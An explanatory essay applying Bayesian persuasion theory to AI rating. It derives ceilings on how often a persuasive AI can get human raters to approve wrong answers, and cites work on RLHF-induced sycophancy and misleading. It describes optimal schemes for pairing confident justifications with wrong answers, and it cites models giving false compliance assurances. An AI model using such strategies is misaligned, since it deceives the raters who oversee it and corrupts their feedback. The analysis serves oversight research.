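# How often can a persuasive AI get raters to approve wrong answers? Bounds from Bayesian persuasion

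## What does the rater decide, and what does the AI control?

Bayesian persuasion is an economic model of how one party can influence another's decision by choosing what information they receive. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduced it with the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants just verdicts. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses only the investigation, such as whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run. He cannot change the facts or the judge's preferences. The judge knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions and draws the correct conclusions from its results, yet the prosecutor still gets more convictions than he would if the investigation fully revealed who was guilty.

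An AI trained on human approval is in much the same position. It produces an answer and a justification, a person with limited time approves or rejects the answer, and training makes whatever won approval more common. If the rater reasons correctly, the theory puts a limit on how often they will approve, however the AI presents its answers, and therefore on how many wrong answers they will approve.

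### The rating task

In the simplest version, an answer is either correct or wrong, and the rater cannot be certain which. The rater reads the justification, then approves or rejects the answer. The rater wants to approve correct answers and reject wrong ones, while the AI's reward depends only on whether the rater approves.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran a similar task in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Raters had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). The question had two possible answers, and raters saw the model's argument for the one it had picked. In a programming version, raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could write their own tests. Raters reported their confidence that the output was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and the researchers counted anything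 above 50% as approval. They warned against reading these reports as true probabilities, because the bonus scheme discouraged raters from answering 50%.

The model describes the rater with three numbers. The base rate, p, is the share of the AI's answers that are correct, and it is also the probability the rater gives an answer of being correct before reading its justification. The posterior is that probability after the rater reads the justification. The approval threshold, t, is the lowest posterior at which the rater approves, and it depends on how bad the rater considers each kind of mistake. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge minds a wrongful conviction as much as a wrongful acquittal, so t = 0.5. A rater who thought approving a wrong answer was three times as bad as rejecting a correct one would need a posterior of at least 0.75.

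From here on, the standard example uses the prosecutor's numbers, p = 0.3 and t = 0.5. A rater who learns nothing from the justifications rejects every answer, because 0.3 is below 0.5, while one who could see the truth would approve the 30% that are correct.

### How training rewards approval

Training on people's ratings is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the basic loop, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. If raters tend to approve wrong answers that come with a confident argument, this loop makes such answers more frequent, regardless of whether the model intends to deceive or what it represents internally about raters or truth.

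Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for the mechanism. In the idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Here r is the response's reward, and β sets how strongly training favours responses with higher rewards. As an invented example, suppose half of a model's wrong answers to a question have a confident justification and half have a hedged one, and the confident ones earn one extra point of reward. Training then raises the confident share of those wrong answers from 50% to 73% at β = 1, and to 88% at β = 2. If the original model never justifies wrong answers confidently, the trained model won't either, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, a model's tendency to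 endorse a user's false belief, but their theorem covers any bounded property of a response.

Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this feedback had probably amplified the shift, and that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company hadn't intended any of this, and Wen and colleagues coined the term "U-Sophistry" (the U stands for "unintended") for misleading behaviour that arises in this way.

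Reward also doesn't determine an AI's motive. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. A language model could likewise learn to write persuasively without having approval as its goal. The bound applies in either case because it covers every way of matching justifications to answers, whether a scheming AI chooses it or training happens to produce it. Training may well not produce the most persuasive one.

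### Signals and what they do to beliefs

If the answers, and so the base rate, are fixed, the AI controls only which justification goes with which answer. A signal is a rule that gives the probability of each message when the answer is correct and when it is wrong. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2015) treats a signal as an algorithm that takes the true state as input and outputs a message, possibly with randomness. A language model sampling text nearly fits this description, but it does not receive the truth as an input and may have no information about whether its answer is right. Kamenica and Gentzkow handle this by defining the "state" as the most informative evidence the sender could produce, so that choosing a signal means choosing how much to obscure that evidence. An AI without full information has fewer signals to choose from, so a limit that holds for a fully informed AI also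 holds for it.

Now suppose that a confident justification accompanies 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, with p = 0.3. These figures are invented, and everything below follows from them by calculation. Out of 1,000 answers:

| Justification | Correct | Wrong | Total | Share correct (posterior) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 270 | 210 | 480 | 0.5625 |
| Not confident | 30 | 490 | 520 | 0.058 |
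| All answers | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 0.3 |

Bayes' rule gives the last column. The probability that an answer is correct, given a confident justification, is the share of all answers that are both correct and confident, divided by the share that are confident:

0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.48 = 0.5625.

With a threshold of 0.5, the rater approves all 480 confident answers and rejects the rest. Of the approved answers, 210 are wrong, which is 21% of all answers. The false-approval rate, the share of wrong answers that the rater approves, is 30%. The rater has still reasoned correctly, because a confidently justified answer is more likely to be correct than not. The rater judges 760 of the 1,000 answers correctly, compared with 700 for someone who rejects everything.

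The two posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, average to the prior belief: 0.48 × 0.5625 + 0.52 × 0.058 ≈ 0.3. This holds for any signal. Multiplying each posterior by the frequency of its message gives the share of all answers that are correct and carry that message, and these shares must add up to the total share of correct answers. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of posteriors Bayes-plausible when its average equals the prior.

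Because of this averaging, the AI can raise the rater's belief after some messages only by lowering it after others. If it attached a confident justification to every answer and the rater knew this, the posterior would stay at 0.3 and the rater would reject everything. In the example, a confident justification persuades the rater because the AI omits it from 70% of the wrong answers.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove the converse, that every Bayes-plausible distribution of posteriors has a signal that produces it. The fraction of correct answers that must come with a given message is the message's posterior times its overall frequency, divided by the base rate. For the confident justification, that is 0.5625 × 0.48 / 0.3 = 0.9, the figure at the start of the example. The search for the most persuasive signal can therefore ignore wording and consider only which sets of posteriors average to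 p, which makes it a geometry problem.

### Commitment, and what a frozen model provides

The theory also assumes commitment, which means that the sender (here, the AI) fixes its signal, the rule for choosing messages, in advance, and the receiver (the rater) knows that rule. If the sender could instead choose each message freely after seeing the case, the receiver would have to guess at the motive behind it. When the rule is fixed, the choice of signal "establishes the meaning of messages", as Kamenica and Gentzkow put it. A receiver who doesn't know the signal can't use Bayes' rule to interpret a message, which is why *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) takes the sender's policy to be common knowledge.

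Among people, commitment usually needs some outside support. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention prosecutors' legal duty to disclose evidence that favours the accused, public registration of clinical trials before any patient enrols, and schools that settle on a coarse grading policy.

A trained model satisfies the first half of commitment almost automatically. Once developers stop updating its weights and keep the sampling settings and the pool of questions the same, the probability of every text it might produce is fixed, and so is how often confident justifications accompany correct and wrong answers. This holds even if the model reasons at length about what would please the rater, because that reasoning comes from the same weights and is part of the signal.

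The second half is much less secure. Raters have to infer from experience how often the AI is confident when it is wrong, and each training update can change that rate. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) describes a method in which the persuading model explains its information structure in the conversation itself, but that explanation can be inaccurate. If raters are mistaken about the signal, they can approve wrong answers more often than the ceiling allows.

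A lack of commitment alone is less of a worry. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender gains at least as much in their model as in any other communication game, including those where the sender chooses messages freely after learning the truth. So if the rater correctly understands how the AI behaves, losing the ability to commit cannot make the AI more persuasive.

### The model applied to AI

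Several researchers have applied the framework to AI. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) model the AI as an informed sender that commits to a signaling scheme and the human as a receiver who knows the prior and the scheme. The human guesses a string of bits and wants each guess to be right, while the AI wants as many guesses of 1 as possible. Yachbes and Tardos study how much useful information still reaches the human. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) extends the multi-sender version of the framework to a person who consults several AIs with different goals.

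*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) comes closest to the rating problem. Shin asked six models to check a set of fifty files. With the plain request, the models followed the instructed procedure in none of 60 sessions, though they said they would in at least 90% of them. Shin reads these assurances as Bayesian persuasion and argues that RLHF shapes a model's text into a persuasion-optimal signal. The parallel with training is apt, but the data fit the theory poorly. If models never comply, a rater who knows the base rate has a posterior of zero after any promise. The assurances can work only on people who do not know how uninformative they are, and the basic model assumes that the rater does know.

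### Does the model assume a truthful expert?

One objection is that Bayesian persuasion assumes an honest sender, who chooses which parts of the truth to reveal and then reveals them faithfully, whereas the hard problem with an AI is getting it to tell the truth at all. This objection has a basis in the original model, where the prosecutor cannot distort or conceal the result of his investigation once he knows it.

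Honesty here means only that messages follow the fixed rule, which is a statistical relation between messages and correctness. The sentences themselves may be false. If the confident justification in the example reads "I have checked this carefully and it is correct", that sentence is untrue in 210 cases out of 1,000, and the model may have checked nothing in any of the others either. The posterior is still 0.5625, because the rater relies on how often the sentence accompanies correct answers, not on what it says. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) therefore calls the sender's best policy "a calibrated lie" and interprets it as a statement about the incentives of any system optimised to produce a particular decision.

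The assumption does exclude an AI that departs from the rule the rater has in mind. For example, the rater may believe that the AI is confident about 30% of its wrong answers when it is confident about all of them. The rater is then interpreting a different signal from the one the AI is using. The objection still holds in this case, because the rater does not know the signal.

Developers choose the AI's reward, so they can penalise it for failing to reveal the true state when a proof checker or a complete set of tests can establish correctness. There is then little left to persuade anyone about. In the rating task, the penalty would have to come from the rater, who cannot tell for certain which answers deserve it.

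## How high can the best signal push the approval rate?

In the standard example (p = 0.3, t = 0.5), the best signal gets 60% of answers approved, and half of the approved answers are wrong. Kamenica and Gentzkow obtain the same figure in their prosecutor example, where the judge convicts 60% of defendants despite knowing that 70% are innocent. No other signal does better against a rater who knows which signal is being used and reasons correctly. The method that proves this also gives the limit for any other base rate and threshold.

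### Two messages are enough

A language model can write an enormous number of different justifications, which seems to make the search for the best signal hopeless. Proposition 1 of Kamenica and Gentzkow makes it manageable. For any payoff v*, three statements are equivalent:

- Some signal gives the sender an expected payoff of v*.
- Some signal whose only messages are recommended actions, which the receiver always follows, gives the sender v*.
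- Some Bayes-plausible distribution of posteriors gives the sender v* on average.

Recommendations are enough because the AI can replace every justification that leads the rater to approve with the word "approve", and every other justification with "reject", without changing which answers win approval. The posterior after "approve" is a weighted average of the posteriors produced by the justifications it replaces. Each of those was at least t, so the average is too, and the rater still approves. By the same reasoning, the rater still rejects after "reject". Having fifty persuasive styles instead of one therefore gives the AI no advantage.

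The third statement relies on the converse mentioned earlier, that for every Bayes-plausible distribution of posteriors, some signal produces it. In effect, the AI sorts its answers into piles, one for each message, and the rater knows what share of each pile is correct. With 1,000 answers, the AI can choose how many piles to make and what goes into each, as long as the piles together contain exactly 300 correct and 700 wrong answers.

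### Reading the ceiling off a graph

Plotted against the rater's posterior, the AI's payoff is a single step. It is 0 at every posterior below t, because the rater rejects, and 1 at every posterior of t or above, because the rater approves.

A signal with two messages corresponds to two points on this graph. Its average payoff is the height at p of the straight line joining them. The earlier example with confident justifications produced posteriors of 0.058 and 0.5625. The line from (0.058, 0) to (0.5625, 1) has a height of 0.48 at p = 0.3, which matches the 480 approvals out of 1,000.

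The AI wants the line that passes as high as possible above p. The highest points it can reach form the concave envelope, the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the payoff everywhere. For a step at t, the envelope rises in a straight line from (0, 0) to (t, 1) and then stays flat at 1. Kamenica and Gentzkow's Corollary 2 is that the value of the best signal equals the height of the envelope at the prior belief. Below t that height is p/t, and from t upwards it is 1, so the approval ceiling is

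min(1, p/t).

No signal can give the AI an average payoff above the envelope's height at p. The payoff at each posterior is at most the envelope's height there, and because the envelope is concave and the posteriors average to p, the average of those heights is at most its height at p. The AI can reach this bound, since every point on the envelope lies either on the payoff graph or on a line between two points of it. Aumann and Maschler had used very similar mathematics to study repeated games, and called the construction concavification.

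Corollary 2 also shows that persuasion helps exactly when the envelope lies above the payoff at the prior. In the rating task, this holds for any base rate above 0 and below t. From t upwards, the rater approves every answer without a signal, so a signal could only lower the approval rate.

When the rater's prior belief is below t, the AI can gain because its reward for a rejected answer is the same however low the rater's belief is. Lowering the belief about some answers from 0.3 to 0 loses no approvals, since the rater would have rejected them anyway. Bayes-plausibility then lets the AI raise the belief about the other answers from 0.3 to 0.5, where the rater approves them. If the AI's reward were instead linear in the rater's belief, these gains and losses would cancel, and every signal would earn the same reward on average.

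### The best signal in the standard example

With t = 0.5, the sloping part of the envelope touches the payoff at posteriors of 0 and 0.5. The base rate of 0.3 is the average of those two posteriors when 0.5 has a weight of 60% and 0 has a weight of 40%. The best signal therefore sends the favourable message with 600 answers out of 1,000:

| Message | Correct | Wrong | Total | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
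| Favourable | 300 | 300 | 600 | 0.5 |
| Unfavourable | 0 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| All answers | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 0.3 |

Every correct answer gets the favourable message, and so do 300 of the 700 wrong ones (3/7). Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the prosecutor has only one optimal investigation, which follows the same rule. It always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so with probability 3/7 when he is innocent.

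The earlier signal produced only 480 approvals because it was wasteful in two ways. It left 30 correct answers without a confident justification, although each would have made the confident message more believable. It also gave a posterior of 0.5625 when 0.5 would have been enough, so the AI could have given confident justifications to more wrong answers and the rater would still have approved. Kamenica and Gentzkow generalise both points. Under an optimal signal, a receiver who takes the sender's least preferred action is certain that it is the right one. When she takes an action the sender likes better, she is, apart from some special cases, on the verge of choosing differently.

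The best signal makes the rater no more accurate than having no signal. They approve 300 correct answers and reject 400 wrong ones, so they judge 700 out of 1,000 correctly. They would also get 700 right by rejecting every answer unread, and the less persuasive signal led to 760. Yachbes and Tardos prove a version of this for any number of independent yes-or-no questions with a threshold of one half. Whenever the AI uses a scheme that is optimal for itself, the human does exactly as well as they would from the prior alone.

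The favourable message is persuasive because the AI gives up 400 answers. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe the same pattern in sales. A car dealer may tell some buyers that a model is wrong for them, which earns credibility and makes the remaining buyers more willing to pay, ideally just willing enough to buy. In the optimal case, customers gain nothing overall from the dealer's advice, even though it is honest.

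The AI can come fairly close to the ceiling with a much cruder signal, without working out how many wrong answers the rater would approve alongside the correct ones. In one of their proofs, Yachbes and Tardos use a scheme that translates easily to the rating task. The AI pairs each answer with a second one drawn at random from the same pool, then tells the rater how many of the two are correct without saying which. The rater approves if both are correct, and also if exactly one is, because their posterior is then 0.5 by symmetry. With p = 0.3, at least one of the two is correct 51% of the time, so the rater approves 51% of answers, and 21% of all answers are both wrong and approved.

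### Formulas for any base rate and threshold

The same reasoning gives the general formulas. Suppose the share of correct answers, p, is below the threshold, t. The best signal sends the favourable message for every correct answer and for as many wrong ones as the threshold permits. If those wrong answers are a share w of all answers, the posterior after the favourable message is p/(p + w). Setting this equal to t gives w = p(1−t)/t. If p is at least t, the rater approves everything and w is 1−p.

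| | p below t | p at or above t |
|---|---|---|
| Approval ceiling | p/t | 1 |
| Wrong-approval ceiling (share of all answers) | p(1−t)/t | 1−p |
| Highest false-approval rate (share of wrong answers) | p(1−t)/(t(1−p)) | 1 |
| Wrong share of approvals under the best signal | 1−t | 1−p |

In both cases, the wrong-approval ceiling is min(1−p, p(1−t)/t). In the standard example, this ceiling is 0.3 and the highest false-approval rate is 3/7. Yachbes and Tardos published the matching result for a threshold of one half. The overall approval rate is at most min(1, 2p), and an optimal rule recommends approval in wrong cases with probability p/(1−p).

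In terms of odds, the false-approval rate is the odds that an answer is correct, p/(1−p), divided by the odds the rater requires, t/(1−t). For each correct answer, the AI can get (1−t)/t wrong ones approved. That is one wrong answer per correct answer at t = 0.5, and one wrong answer for every nine correct ones at t = 0.9.

Whatever the signal, the share of approved answers that are wrong is at most 1−t. The rater approves a message's answers only when at least a share t of them are correct, so at most a share 1−t are wrong. Since this holds for each approved message, it also holds for all approved answers together. The limit does not depend on the base rate. If a rater has a threshold of 0.9 and accurate posteriors, they can be sure that at least 90% of the answers they approve are correct, even if they don't know how often the AI is right.

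### A one-line proof

The ceiling doesn't actually need a graph. Let q be the rater's posterior, which varies from answer to answer and averages to p. Then

p = average of q ≥ t × (share of answers with q ≥ t),

and dividing by t gives an approval rate of at most p/t. This is Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity that is never negative can be far above its average. If the average income in a town is $30,000 and nobody's income is negative, at most 60% of the residents can earn $50,000 or more.

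At most a share p/t of all answers are approved, and at most a share 1−t of those are wrong, so wrong approvals make up at most (1−t)p/t of all answers. They also cannot exceed 1−p, the share of all answers that are wrong.

Yachbes and Tardos apply the same argument with a threshold of one half. At least half of the approved cases must be genuine, and only a fraction p of all cases are genuine, so the approval rate is at most 2p. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (2019) extends the argument to problems with more than two possible states and a limited number of messages. In that setting, the receiver acts only when the posterior of some state reaches a threshold T, so T times the probability of acting is at most the combined prior probability of the states whose posteriors the messages raise to at least T.

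The proof is short because it assumes only that the rater's posteriors are correct on average and that the rater never approves an answer when the posterior is below t. It needs no assumptions about the AI's reward or knowledge, or about the number or content of its messages.

### An AI that wants wrong answers approved

So far the AI has earned the same reward for any approval. An AI rewarded only when the rater approves a wrong answer could not cause more of these errors, because the Markov proof doesn't depend on the AI's reward. A new graph shows that the ceiling for such an AI is exactly the same.

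An AI that wants wrong answers approved has an expected payoff of 0 at posteriors below t. At a posterior q of t or higher, its payoff is 1−q, the probability that an approved answer is wrong. The graph jumps to a height of 1−t at the threshold and then slopes down to 0 at a posterior of 1. The envelope runs straight from the origin to the top of the jump and then follows the downward slope. Its height is p(1−t)/t at a base rate p below t, and 1−p above t. By this calculation, this AI can get wrong answers approved no more often than an AI that only wants approval and uses its best signal.

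Below t, even the signal is the same. The malicious AI gains nothing when the rater approves a correct answer, but it still attaches the favourable message to every correct answer, because the rater will approve wrong answers only if enough correct ones carry the same message. If it withheld the message from 100 of the 300 correct answers in the standard example, it could get only 200 wrong answers approved instead of 300.

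An AI rewarded only for approved correct answers earns the maximum if the rater approves all 300 of them. It can achieve this by revealing the truth or by using the signal that also gets 300 wrong answers approved, so the reward gives it no reason either to mislead the rater or to avoid doing so. To make the truthful signal strictly better, the reward would need some penalty for approved wrong answers.

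### A more accurate AI can get more wrong answers through

The wrong-approval ceiling rises with the base rate until p = t and falls after that. For a rater who approves only at 90% confidence, the formulas give these values:

| Base rate p | Approval ceiling | Wrong-approval ceiling | Highest false-approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 33.3% | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| 0.6 | 66.7% | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 10% | 100% |
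| 0.95 | 100% | 5% | 100% |

When an AI improves from 30% to 90% accuracy, it makes far fewer mistakes, but the number it can get approved triples. At this threshold, the rater can approve up to one wrong answer for every nine correct ones. Out of 1,000 answers, an AI with 300 correct can get up to 33 wrong ones approved, while an AI with 900 correct can get all 100 of its wrong ones approved. Above 90% accuracy, the AI can still get every wrong answer approved, so each mistake it eliminates reduces the maximum number of wrong approvals by one.

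At most 10% of approved answers are wrong at every base rate in the table, but the total number of wrong approvals can still grow because the rater approves more answers. For any threshold t, the share of all answers that are both wrong and approved peaks at 1−t, when the base rate is just high enough for the rater to approve answers unread. The effect of changing t is harder to work out, because a stricter rater also approves fewer answers.

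### Do further rounds of argument help?

A hesitant rater might ask for more detail, and the AI might keep offering arguments until one succeeds. Statisticians discussed a similar worry about experimenters who keep collecting data until the results support their favourite hypothesis. In the discussion recorded in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, 1962), Armitage asked whether an experimenter who continued long enough could be sure of misleading a Bayesian. Savage replied that this was as impossible as building a perpetual-motion machine.

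Savage's example was an urn that holds either three red balls and one black, or three black and one red. He imagines himself determined to convince someone that the urn is mostly red. He draws balls, putting each one back, and stops only when the evidence favours "mostly red" by a factor of at least 10. The factor is 3 raised to the power of the number of reds minus the number of blacks, so he needs a lead of three reds, which gives a factor of 27. If the urn is mostly black, general principles limit his chance of ever reaching a factor of 10 to at most 1 in 10. His exact chance is 1 in 27, and otherwise he never stops drawing.

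The ceiling formula reproduces these figures. If both kinds of urn are equally likely at the start, the prior odds are 1, and a listener who requires odds of 10 has a false-approval rate of at most 1/10. The evidence jumps from a factor of 9 to 27, so whenever Savage meets the standard of 10, he also meets a standard of 27. At that standard the formula gives a ceiling of 1/27, which his sampling plan reaches exactly.

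Kerridge proved a general version of the bound in 1963, and Fowlie (2021), in *Derivation of Kerridge's law*, writes out the steps without assuming that the hypotheses start out equally likely. Applied to the rating task, the proof goes as follows. Let D be the full record of what the rater has read by the time they approve. Approval requires the odds in favour of "correct" to have reached t/(1−t). By Bayes' rule, those odds are the prior odds multiplied by P(D | correct)/P(D | wrong). Rearranging gives

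P(D | wrong) ≤ P(D | correct) × p(1−t)/(t(1−p)).

We then sum both sides over every record that ends in approval. The left side becomes the probability that the rater ever approves a wrong answer. On the right, the probabilities P(D | correct) add up to at most 1, so the false-approval rate is at most p(1−t)/(t(1−p)), the same limit as for a single message.

A whole conversation is in effect one long message, so the AI gains nothing by splitting it into rounds, adapting each argument to the rater's last reply or choosing when to stop. *Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1996) shows that exceptions can arise when probabilities violate countable additivity, a technical condition on infinite collections of events. If conversations have a maximum length, only finitely many are possible, and these exceptions cannot arise.

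More rounds can help an AI whose first message was badly chosen, but only up to the ceiling. After the 480 approvals in the earlier example, the rater has rejected 520 answers, of which 30 are correct. A second round could group those 30 with 30 wrong ones and win approval for all 60. That would bring the total to 540 approvals, including 240 wrong answers, while the best signal gets 600 approvals, including 300 wrong answers, in a single round. An AI that starts with the best signal gains nothing from more rounds, because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender cannot gain by providing more information after any message from an optimal signal.

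The protection comes from updating on everything in the record, including the arguments that failed. As Fowlie points out, a researcher who relies on p-values, a standard measure of statistical significance, lacks this protection and can keep sampling until the p-value is as small as they like. A rater who judged each new argument without remembering the failed ones would also lack it.

### Why the ceiling survives without commitment

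The best signal requires the AI to send the unfavourable message for 400 wrong answers, even though the favourable message would have won approval. A sender free to choose in each case would be tempted to send the favourable message every time. The value under commitment is still an upper limit for such a sender.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove this in the web appendix to their paper for a broad class of communication games. The sender privately receives some information and picks a message, which may carry a cost that depends on what the sender knows. These games include cheap talk, where the sender can say anything at no cost, games in which lying is costly, and games in which the sender can withhold evidence but not falsify it. The proof covers any equilibrium, in which the sender chooses best given the receiver's reactions and the receiver interprets messages correctly given the sender's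 behaviour.

In such an equilibrium, the rater approves after certain messages, which accompany correct answers at one rate and wrong answers at another. An AI with commitment could replace these messages with a single "approve" recommendation and commit to sending it at the same two rates. The rater was willing to approve after each original message, so they are also willing to approve after the recommendation. The committed AI can therefore get at least as many approvals, and a different signal might get it more.

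In the rating task, the Markov proof leads to the same conclusion more directly. A rater who correctly understands the AI's behaviour has posteriors that average to p, whether or not the AI committed to that behaviour in advance. With pure cheap talk in the standard example, the AI would send its most persuasive message with every answer, and the approval rate would fall to zero. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) considers senders between full commitment and cheap talk, who follow the announced rule only with some probability. These senders also never do better than under full commitment.

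Being able to hide results does not necessarily leave the sender worse off. Kamenica and Gentzkow analyse a variant in which the receiver knows which investigation the sender chose, but the sender sees the result privately and may reveal all, part or none of it, but cannot lie. The possible outcomes are the same as in the original model if the receiver always has a single best action. The equivalent for an AI would be a rater who knows which tests the AI ran but sees only the results it chooses to report. A rater who reasons correctly will treat a missing result as a bad sign, so the AI can't gain by leaving it out.

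### What if the rater is exactly indifferent?

The best signal brings the rater to a posterior of exactly t, where approving and rejecting are equally good. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the receiver then does what the sender prefers. This assumption favors the AI, so the ceiling holds however the rater breaks ties, though tie-breaking could affect whether the AI can get close to it.

How the rater breaks ties usually matters very little. If the rater in the standard example rejects when indifferent, the AI can attach the favourable message to slightly fewer wrong answers and raise the posterior to 0.51, which gives an approval rate of 0.3/0.51, or 58.8%. At a posterior of 0.501, the rate is 59.9%. The AI can get arbitrarily close to 60% but can't reach it.

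Lipnowski and colleagues show that this kind of adjustment is possible if there are finitely many states and actions, the prior gives every state positive probability, and each of the receiver's actions is the single best choice at some belief. The last condition holds here when t is less than 1, because approval is the single best choice at any posterior above t and rejection at any posterior below t.

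They also alter the judge example so that the condition fails. The judge can now acquit, impose a life sentence or impose the death penalty, and she regards the two sentences as equally good. The probability of guilt is 0.25, and the prosecutor's payoff is 1 for a life sentence, 0 for an acquittal and −1 for the death penalty. If the judge settles ties in his favour, the best investigation gives him an expected payoff of 0.5. If she settles them against him, the same investigation gives him −0.5, and he does best to reveal nothing. Making the judge slightly more confident of guilt no longer helps, because she is indifferent between the two sentences at every belief. A rating form could create the same problem if it offered two kinds of approval that the rater considers interchangeable but that earn the AI very different rewards.

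The AI, or the training process that shapes it, may also not know the threshold exactly. If it aims for a posterior of 0.5 and the rater requires 0.52, the rater rejects every answer, and approval drops from 60% to zero. A small margin prevents this. Aiming for 0.53 would secure approval for 56.6% of answers from any rater whose threshold is at most 0.53. *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky, 2026) shows that, with finitely many states and actions, the sender's best value is robust to small errors about the receiver's preferences exactly when it is robust to unfavourable tie-breaking. Both kinds of robustness hold for almost all receiver preferences.

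The exceptions can occur in practice. Gradwohl and colleagues describe a gatekeeper who suffers badly for approving an unqualified applicant and not at all for rejecting a good one. This gatekeeper approves only when certain, which in the rating task means t = 1. The approval ceiling is then p, since an AI that revealed the truth could get every correct answer approved. But even when certain that an answer is correct, such a rater is indifferent between approving and rejecting it. Any extra reluctance to approve makes rejection better at every posterior and reduces the approval rate to zero. In either case the rater never approves a wrong answer, so the wrong-approval ceiling is zero.

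## How much does a stricter approval threshold help?

When an AI is right 30% of the time, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the wrong-approval ceiling from 30% of all answers to 3.3%. The formulas above give these values for p = 0.3, with the middle three columns as shares of all answers:

| Threshold t | Approval ceiling | Correct and approved | Wrong and approved | Highest false-approval rate |
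|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 30% | 30% | 42.9% |
| 0.75 | 40% | 30% | 10% | 14.3% |
| 0.9 | 33.3% | 30% | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| 0.99 | 30.3% | 30% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The stricter rater still approves every correct answer. The AI attaches the favourable message to all of them, because each one lets it attach the same message to some wrong answers too. The approval rate therefore falls towards 30% as the rater gets stricter, but not below it.

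Raising the threshold has no effect until it exceeds the base rate of correct answers. If 95% of an AI's answers are correct, a rater approves every answer without reading it, whether the threshold is 0.9 or 0.95. At a threshold of 0.99, the maximum share of answers that are wrong but approved drops from 5% to 0.96%.

The table also assumes that the AI adapts to each new threshold, since a signal designed to just meet a threshold of 0.5 would get no approvals from a stricter rater.

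### Deriving the threshold from the stakes

Suppose the rater gains g from approving a correct answer, loses L from approving a wrong one, and neither gains nor loses from a rejection. At a posterior of q, approval is worth qg − (1−q)L on average. This is at least zero when

q ≥ L/(L + g),

so t = L/(L + g). A rater who loses nine times as much from a wrong approval as they gain from a right one has a threshold of 0.9.

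Medicine has long used this rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's classic version, which finds the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have the same expected utility. *Decision curve analysis revisited* points out that this threshold depends on how someone weighs the two kinds of error, so it varies between clinicians and between patients.

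*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the formula in reverse to set scoring rules for AI tests. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1−t) points. With t = 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% confident.

In the rating task, (1−t)/t equals g/L. When p is below t, wrong approvals can therefore make up at most pg/L of all answers, and doubling the harm of a mistake halves this limit. Each wrong approval does harm L, so the average harm per answer is at most pg, which doesn't depend on L.

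The rater also gains pg from the correct answers, so their net gain is zero. Take g = 1 and L = 9, with 1,000 answers of which 300 are correct. Under the AI's best signal, the rater approves the 300 correct answers and 33.3 wrong ones, gaining 300 from the correct answers and losing 300 from the wrong ones. They would also have ended up with zero by rejecting every answer unread, and would have gained 300 if they had known which answers were correct.

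When the threshold t comes from the rater's own stakes and p is below t, the AI brings the posterior to exactly t, where approval is worth nothing to the rater on average. If the rater becomes stricter because mistakes have become more harmful, they approve fewer wrong answers, but each one does more harm.

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) finds the same result in a model of drug approval. A company pays for trials, the results are public, and the company can ask the regulator for approval only once. It stops testing as soon as the regulator is just willing to approve, and the regulator gets no value from the information. As the costs of research and delay shrink to zero, the company's payoff approaches the one that Kamenica and Gentzkow calculated for a sender who can choose any signal.

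### Committing to a stricter standard

The rater can do better by demanding more than their stakes imply. Suppose the stakes are even (g = L = 1), so that the rater's own threshold is 0.5, but the rater commits to a higher standard and the AI adapts to it. The model then gives the following results for 1,000 answers, 300 of them correct:

| Committed standard | Correct approved | Wrong approved | Rater's net gain |
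|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 33 | 267 |
| 0.99 | 300 | 3 | 297 |

A standard of 0.75 already gives the rater two-thirds of the value of knowing the truth. For a standard s above both p and the rater's own threshold, the rater's average gain per answer is p(g − L(1−s)/s), which rises towards pg as s approaches 1.

Kamenica and Gentzkow describe the extreme case in a footnote. If one action is always the worst for the sender and both sides can commit, the receiver can threaten to take that action whenever any uncertainty remains. The sender then does best to reveal everything. In the rating task, the rater threatens to reject every answer that might be wrong. The AI can win approval only by identifying correct answers beyond doubt, so it gets 300 approvals instead of 600, all for correct answers.

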